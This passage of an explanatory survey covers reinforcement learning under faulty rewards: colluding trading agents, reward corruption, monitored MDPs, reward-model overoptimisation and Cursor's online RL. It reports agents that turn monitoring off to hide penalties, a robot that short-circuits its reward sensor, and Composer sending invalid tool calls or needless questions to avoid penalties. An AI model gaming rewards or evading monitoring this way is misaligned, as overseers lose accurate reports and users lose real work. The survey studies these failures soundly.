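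Instead, the noise had made the agents too cautious. A large order can lose a lot of money if noise traders happen to buy at the same time and push up the price. After a big loss, the agent lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders and stops placing them, so it rarely discovers that the estimate is too low. If luck makes an estimate too high, the agent keeps taking that action and soon corrects the error. Large orders are more exposed to chance, so their estimates are more likely to end up too low.

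Random errors in a reward therefore average out only if the agent keeps trying the action. Here the rewards measured profit accurately, but the agents still learned a false estimate from them. Both agents made the same mistake, so neither faced strong competition and both earned more.

These profits came at the expense of other people in the market. In the simulation with little noise, each agent earned about 54 per period, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108 in total. If the agents' profits were 10% above the competitive level, about 10 of that 108 came from reduced competition. Prices also reflected the assets' true values less closely.

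None of this harm lowered the agents' rewards. A designer could add a penalty for it, but would first have to decide how much profit is too much, which a regulator might do only long after the trades. Even then, the law may be unclear. Dou and colleagues point out that antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, and these agents had neither. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" for this reason, arguing that a secret agreement requires an agreement and wrongdoing requires intent. This is a reasonable objection to calling the behaviour illegal, but it doesn't change who gained and who lost. According to Dou and colleagues, the SEC has also warned that such behaviour is possible.

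### Do the agents really punish each other?

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that high profits alone are not evidence of collusion, because a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who stops cooperating. To test for punishment, they copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to compete harder for one period, and compare how the other agent behaves in the copy and the original. Both versions use the same random numbers, so any difference beyond small computing variations comes from the forced change.

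In Tran and Yu's trading market, Q-learning agents moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel-like trading, but they did not punish an agent for trading more aggressively, and that agent made more money. Agents that cared only about the current period traded even more cautiously, although fear of future punishment could not have influenced them. Tran and Yu traced the result to the learning error that Dou and colleagues had described. The result disappeared when the program also updated its estimates for orders the agent had not placed.

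This supports Dou and colleagues' second explanation but doesn't refute the first. The market Tran and Yu describe has informed traders, noise traders and a market maker, but none of the investors who ignore news. Dou and colleagues had predicted that punishment would not work in a market with few such investors.

Tran and Yu also tested agents based on language models. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by having it trade against copies of itself. It learned to order a quantity equal to the asset's stated value, whatever its rival did. In one market, this habit happened to earn 15% more than competitive trading would have, about what a cartel would earn. The much larger GPT-5.5, which received instructions but no special training, traded close to the competitive level. The same profit can therefore come from punishment, a learning error or a habit, and each needs a different remedy.

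Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, found stronger evidence of punishment in the task that Nevmyvaka and colleagues had studied 20 years earlier. Two agents each had to sell 100 units of the same asset over ten periods. Each agent's reward depended only on its own shortfall against the starting price. Selling quickly lowers the price for both, so they do better together if both sell slowly. But each can gain by selling early, before the other's sales push the price down.

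The researchers trained ten pairs of agents for 40,000 sales each. In every pair, both agents had lower costs than competitive sellers would have. They then worked out a profitable way to break the pattern and forced one agent to make the first trade of that plan. The other agent responded to the price change by selling more over the next four periods. In every pair, whichever agent went first lost more from this response than it had gained. Retaliating made almost no difference to the second agent's own average result.

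Two agents can therefore learn to punish competition from a shortfall reward that works well for a single agent. The simulation had almost no random price movement, which made it easy for each agent to detect the other's trades. Real markets are much noisier, so punishment may be harder to learn there.

Designers may be able to prevent collusion without knowing the right level of profit. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports that, in a game where two sellers set prices, some learning methods settled on competitive prices where Q-learning had led to high ones. Koulouris and Campajola's method, CURB, reduced collusion in simulated pricing and production games. It penalises agents for changing their behaviour in response to past events and trains them on invented cases in which nobody punishes a rival. There is less evidence for either approach in trading, where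 an agent often has good reasons to respond to past prices.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The harm from reduced competition builds up gradually, but a fast program can also do severe damage before anyone intervenes. Faulty software did this at the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, though no learning agent was involved.

Knight used a program called a router to send its customers' orders to exchanges. The SEC found that the firm had left an unused, defective function in the router, then installed new code incorrectly in late July. On 1 August, some orders triggered the old function, and the router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

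The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* against Knight reports that the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders. At that average rate of nearly 1,500 trades a second, a person who noticed the problem and stopped the router after one minute would have been too late to prevent about 89,000 trades.

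Knight was left with several billion dollars in unwanted positions and eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes. The official judgement came more than 14 months later, on 16 October 2013. Knight accepted a formal censure and a $12 million penalty, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*.

A learning agent could have received the losses as negative rewards long before the SEC acted, but those rewards would not have undone the trades it had already made.

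### Limits that do not depend on the reward

Regulators therefore require safeguards that work regardless of a program's objective. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. NYU School of Law's case record, *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, lists both requirements among the provisions that the SEC accused Knight of violating.

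Such a limit can act faster than a person. Knight's router traded an average of about 147,000 shares a second. At that rate, a cap of one million shares on the total for those 212 orders would have stopped the router after about seven seconds. The firm would still have had to choose the cap in advance and make sure the faulty router could not bypass it.

European Union rules also require a kill function. Under Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. The kill function can't reverse completed trades, and a person or a monitoring program has to decide when to use it.

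These safeguards would work the same way on a learning agent as on a faulty router. They resemble the Safety Cage that could switch off InnoCube's learned controller. Spooner and colleagues capped their market maker's inventory at 10,000 shares in either direction and also used the reward to keep it much smaller.

But limits on size and risk do not detect reduced competition. Winston Dou told Fortune (2025) that financial regulators want to preserve both stability and competition. Trading limits mainly protect stability by stopping programs that trade too much, while agents that have learned not to compete trade too little. In the simplified example, each agent buys three units instead of four, so a cap on orders would not affect them, and a risk manager might approve of the smaller orders as cautious.

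Tran and Yu's test could find some of these agents before a firm uses them. The firm could run copies of its agent in a simulated market, force one copy to compete harder and check whether the others retaliate. However, it would not have its rivals' programs, so the test could not show how the agent would behave against them.

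## Reward channels that report wrong or missing values

The simulated traders learned from profits that the program measured promptly and exactly, but an operator's judgement can arrive with the wrong value or not at all. Whether the agent can still learn the right behaviour depends largely on whether these faults occur at random or vary with the situation.

### Errors that average out

Suppose an operator sends +1 for a good crossing of the yard and −1 for a bad one, and each signal has a probability e of flipping on the way, whatever the robot did. If an action deserves an average signal of r, the robot receives an average of

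(1 − e) × r + e × (−r) = (1 − 2e) × r.

If the sign of each reward is flipped with the same probability e, and e is below 0.5, every action's average reward shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2e, so the best action still has the highest average. For the robot car whose face classifier got the sign wrong 15% of the time, the factor is 0.7. Suppose the operator would approve of 80% of crossings by a north route and 60% by a south route. With rewards of +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval, the true averages are 0.6 and 0.2, and the robot receives averages of 0.42 and 0.14. The north route still has the higher average, but the robot needs a little over twice as many crossings to tell the routes apart equally reliably.

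If rewards are +1 or −1 and each is flipped with a known probability e, a designer can divide each recorded reward by 1 − 2e to restore the true averages. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) applies a similar correction using a confusion matrix, which lists the probability that each true reward is recorded as each possible value. The method can estimate this matrix from repeated observations, but only if an action's true reward is always the same. If the true reward can vary, an action that receives +1 in 85% of cases might be good every time and have 15% of its rewards flipped, or it might be bad 15% of the time and have none flipped.

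Errors that are equally likely in every situation can still change the best policy if the signals are not symmetrical around zero. If the operator sends 1 for good and 0 for bad, and each signal is flipped with probability e, the average signal is e + (1 − 2e) × r, where r is the correct signal. The robot therefore collects at least e per step on average, which has the same effect as too much praise. With e = 0.15 and γ = 0.99, driving about forever is worth 15, while finishing the task for a reward of 1 is worth at most 0.85 and ends the run. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) points out that errors described by a confusion matrix can also change which policy is best. For example, if software records a 10 as a 0 in 60% of cases, the 10 averages only 4, which is less than a reliably recorded 5.

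### Errors that follow the situation

Now suppose the camera on the north route faces low sun, so the operator misjudges 40% of crossings there but only 10% on the south route.

| Route | True average | Share of signals flipped | Average received |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.6 | 40% | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| South | 0.2 | 10% | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |

The south route now looks better, although the signals on both routes are right more often than wrong. More data makes the robot more likely to choose the wrong route. After 100 crossings of each route, random variation still gives it a 39% chance of ranking the north route first. After 10,000, that chance is about 0.2%. Dividing by the right factor for each route would fix the ranking, but this requires knowing how often the operator is wrong on each one.

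### Why no agent can solve the general problem

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied how well an agent can do when it doesn't know where its rewards are wrong. They add a corruption function to the usual Markov decision process. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent receives

Cₛ(R(s)),

where Cₛ can turn any true reward in that state into any other. In states without corruption, Cₛ leaves the reward unchanged. The researchers measure regret in true reward, so an agent gains nothing from a high reward that is false.

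In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading. The boat race fits the same model because the game gave a high score in the lagoon, where the designers would have given a low reward.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the agent receives the same rewards in both. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in them. If it earns a total true reward of G over t steps in one world, it earns t − G in the other.

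Suppose an agent could earn anything from 0 to 100 over 100 steps. An agent that earns 90 has a regret of 10, but in the mirror world, where the true rewards are reversed, the same behavior earns 10 and has a regret of 90. The two regrets always add up to 100, so at least one is 50 or more. The house robot could distrust the reward it observes in the shower and bake cakes instead, but its observations fit equally well with a world in which the cake rewards are false and the shower is best.

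This theorem makes the extreme assumption that the received rewards can be unrelated to the true ones. Everitt and colleagues therefore also considered an easier setting, in which only a few states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. They tested an agent that treats received rewards only as evidence and tries to maximise its expected true reward. In the worst case, it still misses almost all the available true reward. With 25 states that might be corrupt, its regret can reach 0.96 per step.

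After visiting every state, this agent settles on the one it believes is best. But the same rewards could come from a world where that state is corrupt and nearly worthless, and the agent can't tell the two worlds apart. This is a worst case, not necessarily a likely one. If corrupt states were scattered at random, an agent would rarely settle on one. However, an agent that seeks the highest reward is drawn to any state where an error inflates the reward.

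### Judging a state from somewhere else

An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never receives evidence against a false reward there. Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in another state.

Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives corrupt information. An ordinary agent receives 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0 if state 2 is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if state 1 is corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the agent receives information about both rewards in each state. If both states report 0 and 1, those must be the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

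If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward from a report received in a state that the designers have made safe, such as a laboratory, or from a majority vote among reports from more than 2q states. With three corrupt states, reports from seven different states are enough, because at least four must be correct. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent with such information for every state eventually learns all the true rewards, and its average regret falls to zero.

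The proof assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a judgement, not on which state is being judged. In the yard, the robot could drive out of the sun and ask the operator about the north route again. This would help if glare had only garbled the operator's reply. If the operator were judging a washed-out picture, they would need a new one from another angle. If the operator mistakenly believes that wet mud is firm, every report will contain the same error, and a majority vote will not correct it.

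### Choosing at random among good options

When no independent judgement is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest using quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, to make the agent optimise reward less strongly. The agent visits every state, lists those whose received reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there. An inflated reward can put a state on the list, but it doesn't make the agent more likely to choose that state than any other on the list.

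The guarantee for this method requires many good states. For every threshold δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the N states must have a true reward of δ or more. The list then contains at least (1 − δ)N states, of which at most q are corrupt, so the average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)N)).

A higher threshold excludes more mediocre states but shortens the list, so the agent is more likely to pick a corrupt state. The guarantee is strongest when the threshold δ = 1 − √(q/N). With 1,000 states and one corrupt state, the threshold is about 0.97 and the list has at least 32 states. The agent then has at most a 3% chance of picking the corrupt state, and its average regret is no more than about 0.06 per step.

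Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile gave a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles with a reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The table shows average rewards, with three thresholds for the quantilising agent.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning, received | Q-learning, true | Quantilising, true (δ = 0.2) | Quantilising, true (δ = 0.5) | Quantilising, true (δ = 0.8) |
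|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, regardless of the number of goals. Adding ordinary randomness barely helped. An agent that chose actions at random, favouring those with higher estimated returns, earned a true reward of at most 0.11.

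With four goals, a quantilising agent that picks evenly among the goals and the corrupt tile should average 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is close to the results. Each run still depends on luck, because one that settles on the corrupt tile earns almost nothing. With one goal, the same strategy should average 0.45, but all three versions did worse. The grid also had far fewer good tiles than the guarantee requires.

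Few real tasks let an agent collect a high reward by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues extend the method to agents that have to keep moving, but the guarantee weakens when the agent spends much of its time travelling between good states. They also call this version impractical because the agent would have to evaluate every possible fixed policy.

### Rewards that exist but go unseen

A missing reward is a different problem because the agent can tell that it has received nothing but must still decide what that means. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that spills water while its owner is out. The owner would have disapproved, so the spill has a negative reward even though the robot never receives it.

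In a monitored Markov decision process, the environment produces a reward at every step, and a separate monitor determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor can have its own states, such as on and off, and its own penalties. The agent tries to maximise the total reward, including rewards it doesn't see, minus any monitoring penalties.

In one example, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, and can choose before each move whether to be monitored. Between A and B, moving in one direction gives a reward of −10 and returning gives 2. Between B and C, the corresponding rewards are −1 and 1. If the agent records an unseen reward as zero, it can avoid recording negative rewards by turning monitoring off for those moves.

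| Round trip | True total | Total if unseen rewards count as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | −8 | +2 |
| Between B and C | 0 | +1 |

The agent therefore prefers to move between A and B. After ten round trips, its recorded reward is 20, but its true reward is -80. In the earlier yard example, counting missing rewards as zeros only diluted the penalty for mud. Here the agent controls which rewards are missing, so it learns to keep its penalties from being recorded.

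Parisi and colleagues tested five ways of handling missing rewards on three small grids. Reaching a goal gave a reward of 1, and each monitored step gave a penalty of 0.2. The second and third grids also had cells with a penalty of 10. On the third, the agent had to press a button to switch the monitor on or off.

| Treatment of a missing reward | Simple grid | Grid with penalties | Penalties and button |
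|---|---|---|---|
| Record it as zero | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Skip the update | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Learn returns from the task and the monitor separately, then add them | Best policy | Best policy | Failed |
| Learn them separately, but put the task first | Best policy | Best policy | Failed |
| Fill the gap with the average reward seen for that action in that place | Best policy | Best policy | Best policy |

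Each method's result was the same in all 100 runs. The agent that treated missing rewards as zero walked over the penalty cells with monitoring off. The agent that skipped updates when the reward was missing learned to reach the goal only while monitored, so it kept losing reward to monitoring it no longer needed. TAMER also skips updates, but it avoids this problem because it can use its model of the trainer's signals whether or not the trainer is responding.

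Filling in missing rewards with past averages leads to the best policy if three conditions hold. The agent must be able to keep returning to every state, it must sometimes see the reward for every action in every state, and every reward it sees must be correct. Missing rewards still slow learning, and in these tests an agent that saw every reward learned up to twice as fast.

The agent also has to look for rewards it hasn't seen, and optimism, a common exploration strategy, fails at this. Optimistic agents assume that anything unfamiliar is valuable until they learn otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* gives the example of a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large one at the far end, where the agent can see a coin's value only after pressing a button that carries a penalty. An optimistic agent goes to the nearer coin, sees no reward and stays just as optimistic about it. It never presses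 the button because that seems wasteful. *Beyond Optimism* proposes that the agent instead regularly go to the state-action pair it has tried least, including pressing the button, and do so less often as it gains experience.

### Why gaps follow the terrain

If a link loses half of all rewards at random, the average of those that arrive is still correct, but the agent needs about twice as many visits to estimate it as precisely. Losses on a remote link are rarely this evenly spread. Hills and walls block radio signals, so a robot loses contact in the same gully every time it enters. An operator may therefore judge the robot's driving thousands of times on open ground but never in the gully, and more driving won't supply the missing rewards.

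Whether a reward goes missing can also depend on the outcome. Suppose a crossing of the gully goes well 70% of the time and earns 1. In the other 30%, the robot sinks, its antenna drops below the bank, and the operator's −10 never reaches the robot. The true average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3, but every reward that arrives is +1. An agent that fills gaps with the average reward it has seen would learn that the gully is safe, even though every message it received was accurate. Its estimate is reliable only if the chance of losing a reward doesn't depend on the reward's value.

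### What can be guaranteed when a reward is never seen

If an agent can never see the reward for some action, no method can guarantee the best policy, because the agent's experience would be the same whether that reward was high or low. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) aim instead for the policy that would be best if every unobservable reward had the lowest possible value. In their illustration, one path leads to gold and another to a snake. A third leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. Because the agent assumes the worst about the third path, it takes the gold, even if that path leads to the chest.

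Assuming the worst too early would stop the agent from discovering rewards that are merely hard to see. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between two kinds of run. In some, the agent tries to see rewards it has never seen. In the others, it follows the best policy it has found, assuming the worst about any reward still unseen. After n failed attempts to see a reward, the program's upper estimate of the chance of seeing it on the next attempt is

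1 − e^(−β/n),

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and β sets how cautious the program is about giving up. With β = 3, the estimate is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually loses interest.

They prove an upper limit on the number of steps in which the agent's policy falls noticeably short of this cautious target. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance that the agent sees a reward. If a link delivers rewards from one place only 5% of the time, the limit is about 20 times as high as with a perfect link. They also show that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable in a bandit problem.

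In one test, Kazemipour and colleagues' agent had to reach a treasure chest without entering cells whose rewards it could never see. It learned this even when the monitor showed other rewards only 5% of the time. When the researchers told the agent in advance how the monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps. The method from *Beyond Optimism* kept entering the hidden cells because it never corrected its random initial estimates of them. Across 48 further test tasks, Kazemipour and colleagues' method did better than that method on 43 and about equally well on five.

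The hidden cells in the first test had the lowest possible reward, so caution was certain to help. The agent would have avoided them even if they had been harmless. For a rover, the lowest possible reward might represent the loss of the vehicle, and this policy could then keep it out of every valley without a radio link, including valleys with rocks worth studying.

### Carrying judgements over to unseen places

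An agent can be less cautious in places the operator hasn't judged if they resemble places the operator has. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* tests this with a simulated robot that waters plants in a room where it sees rewards only in the left half. The reward is 1 for watering a dry plant, -1 for overwatering and -0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The agent trained a neural network on the left half to predict rewards from what it saw, then used the predictions everywhere. It collected almost the same reward in both halves. If the agent had stored a separate average reward for every situation, it could never have learned whether to water plants on the right.

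The researchers then put cacti in the right half only, where watering one reduced the reward by 1. The robot watered them about as often as it watered the plants, even though its input encoded the two differently. Its predictions were almost perfect wherever it could check them, so nothing in its experience revealed the mistake.

To make the robot more careful, the researchers trained 500 networks on the same visible rewards. This time they put cacti in both halves and added unfamiliar plants to the right half. They repeatedly drew ten networks at random and improved the policy against the one that predicted the least reward. The robot watered one kind of unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often as it had with a single network, and continued to water ordinary plants. This caution depends on the networks disagreeing, because choosing the lowest prediction can't correct an error that all 500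 networks share about a plant nobody has judged.

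## Learned reward models that stand in for the absent person

The plant-watering robot predicted missing rewards from the rewards it could observe. Designers deliberately use the same idea when nobody can watch an agent at work. They ask a person to judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour, fit a reward model to those judgements, and train the agent on the model's predictions, so the person doesn't have to keep up with it. The undersea explorer used such a model to plan its routes. However, the model's predictions may become less accurate as the agent's behaviour changes.

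### Comparing short clips

TAMER had already fitted a model to a trainer's key presses in 2009. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, extended the approach to agents that need far more practice than anyone could watch. Their system does three jobs at once:

1. The agent acts and learns from the rewards that the model predicts.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from recordings of the agent. A person picks the better clip, calls the pair a tie or declines to compare them.
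3. The program refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

None of these jobs has to wait for the others. If an answer arrives an hour late, the program can still match it to the right clips, and the agent has spent the hour learning from the existing reward model.

To fit the model, the program needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians introduced in 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for two clips, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

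P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)).

Suppose the model gives the yard robot 0.5 for each step on gravel and −0.5 for a step in mud. A clip of three gravel steps totals 1.5, and the same clip with mud as the middle step totals 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the operator will prefer the gravel clip 73% of the time. If the operator actually prefers it 95% of the time, the difference should be about 2.9. The program could keep the gravel steps at 0.5 and lower the mud step to about −2.4, without the operator having to score mud directly.

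The formula depends only on differences in total reward between clips, so adding 1 to the reward at every step would not change its predictions for clips of the same length. But it could make driving in circles worth more than reaching the charging post. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to average zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks, because an ending can reveal what the goal is.

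People make mistakes, so the program treats 10% of answers as random. Otherwise, a predicted reward difference of 5 between two clips would mean that the person almost never picks the lower-scoring one, and a single mistake would change the model a lot.

### How few judgements were enough

Christiano and colleagues found that, on eight simulated robot tasks, agents learned nearly as well from 700 human comparisons as from the true reward. They also collected 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, with more mixed results. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Q*bert, it never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

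People took three to five seconds per comparison and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task. They judged less than 1% of the agents' behaviour. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula.

The timing of human answers still affected training. Progress on one robot task was irregular because a contractor did not follow the usual schedule for giving answers. The system also requested comparisons more often early in training, when the model had learned the least.

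Paul Christiano has argued that evaluating open-ended tasks well may take too much work to do for every run, because an evaluator might need to ask many questions or use other tools. For example, an agent needs only one original to copy a picture, but an evaluator has to consider every existing picture to rule out copying. If a careful evaluation takes an hour and an agent completes 10,000 runs a day, one person working eight hours can judge fewer than one run in a thousand. The agent has to learn from the other runs without a direct judgement, so it would still need a reward model even if its link to the evaluator were faster.

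### When the live trainer leaves

A reward model can also take over from a person who has been training an agent in real time. In GUIDE, each of the 50 participants rated the agent for ten minutes in each game. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to predict the ratings from what the agent saw and did. The person then left, and the network supplied the ratings for another ten minutes.

In the treasure and hide-and-seek games, Zhang and colleagues report success rates up to 50% higher than those of an updated version of Deep TAMER with the same amount of human time. The agents also matched ordinary reinforcement learning programs in half the training time. The researchers assessed the network by inspecting its predictions on new runs, but they did not compare these agents with others that continued without it, so how much it contributed to the improvement is unknown.

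Ji and Chen used the same ratings to build a better replacement for the trainer. Each five-second window contains ten short clips, which make 45 pairs. They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's comparisons. In a second version, they collected votes from all 50 models on each pair and trained a final model on those votes, treating a close vote as a weak preference.

The agents then trained without people for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other two games. With the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, the individual models beat GUIDE's in every game, but with all 50 people they did slightly worse in the treasure game. The voting version did best with both groups, and in the two search games it beat rewards that experts had designed by hand.

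The voting version used more than eight hours of human feedback, ten minutes from each of fifty people, while each GUIDE agent learned from one person. But the amount of feedback doesn't fully explain the result, because a single model trained on everyone's data did worse than voting in the search games.

### A model that ages as the agent changes

A reward model is most reliable for behaviour like that in the clips people judged, but training moves the agent away from that behaviour. Christiano and colleagues saw this problem when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same events.

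Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this problem in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Repeatedly asking people would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

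They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original one. One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the small model scores highest. The gold score then follows

R = d(α − βd),

where α sets the early gain and β sets how fast errors in the small model erode it. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. By d = 5, it would be back to zero, where it started. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

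For example, if longer answers were better in all the examples that people judged, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The agent then writes answers far longer than any in the examples, even though the extra length doesn't improve them.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its original version had much the same effect as stopping training early.

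### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy can usefully move for a given number of comparisons. In their simplified model, the improvement in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed divergence from the original policy, σ measures how much answers vary in quality, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further from the original cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

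If p is 0.01, 300,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 8.7. Doubling the comparisons raises the divergence to 9.4 but increases the largest possible improvement by only 4%. Experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters fitted this pattern closely. But the theory assumes that designers choose which pairs to compare without any information about the answers' quality, so it doesn't cover repeated rounds in which earlier judgements shape the next set of answers.

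In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) collected new comparisons from the latest policy and retrained the reward model four times, again with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the improvements became smaller after the third round. Keeping all the old comparisons worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting each round from the original policy was safer, because a policy that had already learned to exploit the reward model often failed to recover.

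New judgements may be unavailable, for example when the operator is out of contact. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) instead applies importance weighting to the old comparisons. If the agent has become twice as likely to give each of two answers, their comparison counts 2 × 2 = 4 times as much. This fits the reward model more closely to the kinds of answer the agent now gives. The method improved results in summarisation and chatbot tests without new labels. As with old rewards, large weights make the correction less reliable.

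Old comparisons can also become outdated when people change their minds. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a remedy from earlier work in which the weight given to a preference decays exponentially with age. This seems to conflict with Wolf and colleagues' advice to keep all comparisons, but they used a gold model whose standards never changed. A designer therefore needs to know whether the agent's behaviour or the operator's standards have changed.

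The problem appears sooner in some training runs than in others. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two language models trained on learned preferences lost eight to nine percentage points in win rate between the second and fifth passes through the training data. A control that stopped training from relying too heavily on one aspect of the preferences prevented the decline. By contrast, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a reward model that slightly underestimated the agent's average accuracy throughout 100 training steps. That run was short, and its questions had answers that the researchers could check.

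### Retraining on users' reactions within hours

A company with many users can collect up-to-date human judgements by releasing each new version of its model and recording how people react. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The 2025 post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes the system.

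In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on later suggestions elsewhere in the code.

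Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of its Tab model and collect data for the next training step. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, or roughly 25 to 33 million in that time. Each user reacted almost immediately, but Tab handled millions of other requests before that reaction could change the model.

The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If usage stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model mainly learned to withhold suggestions that people would have rejected.

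How a missing response is recorded depends on the software. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open re-creation of this system that records a rejection if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds. Suppose users would accept 30% of one kind of suggestion, but distraction makes them miss the time limit on a fifth of those. The recorded acceptance rate is 24%, so a model with Cursor's 25% threshold would stop making these suggestions, even though users would accept 30% of them.

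Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that they could release a new version every five hours. The reward comes from users' responses, which usually arrive within an hour of a suggested edit. Before each release, the company tests the new version for serious declines in performance.

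In a test with live users, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These are the company's own figures, and they measure early reactions, so they can miss faults that appear later in edits that initially satisfied users.

### Avoiding a bad judgement

Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by sending invalid tool calls, which are the instructions it sends the editor to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to send them on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

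Composer then began to ask unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, since each one works like a bug report. But engineers still had to notice the pattern, and a missing reward does not by itself prompt users to complain.

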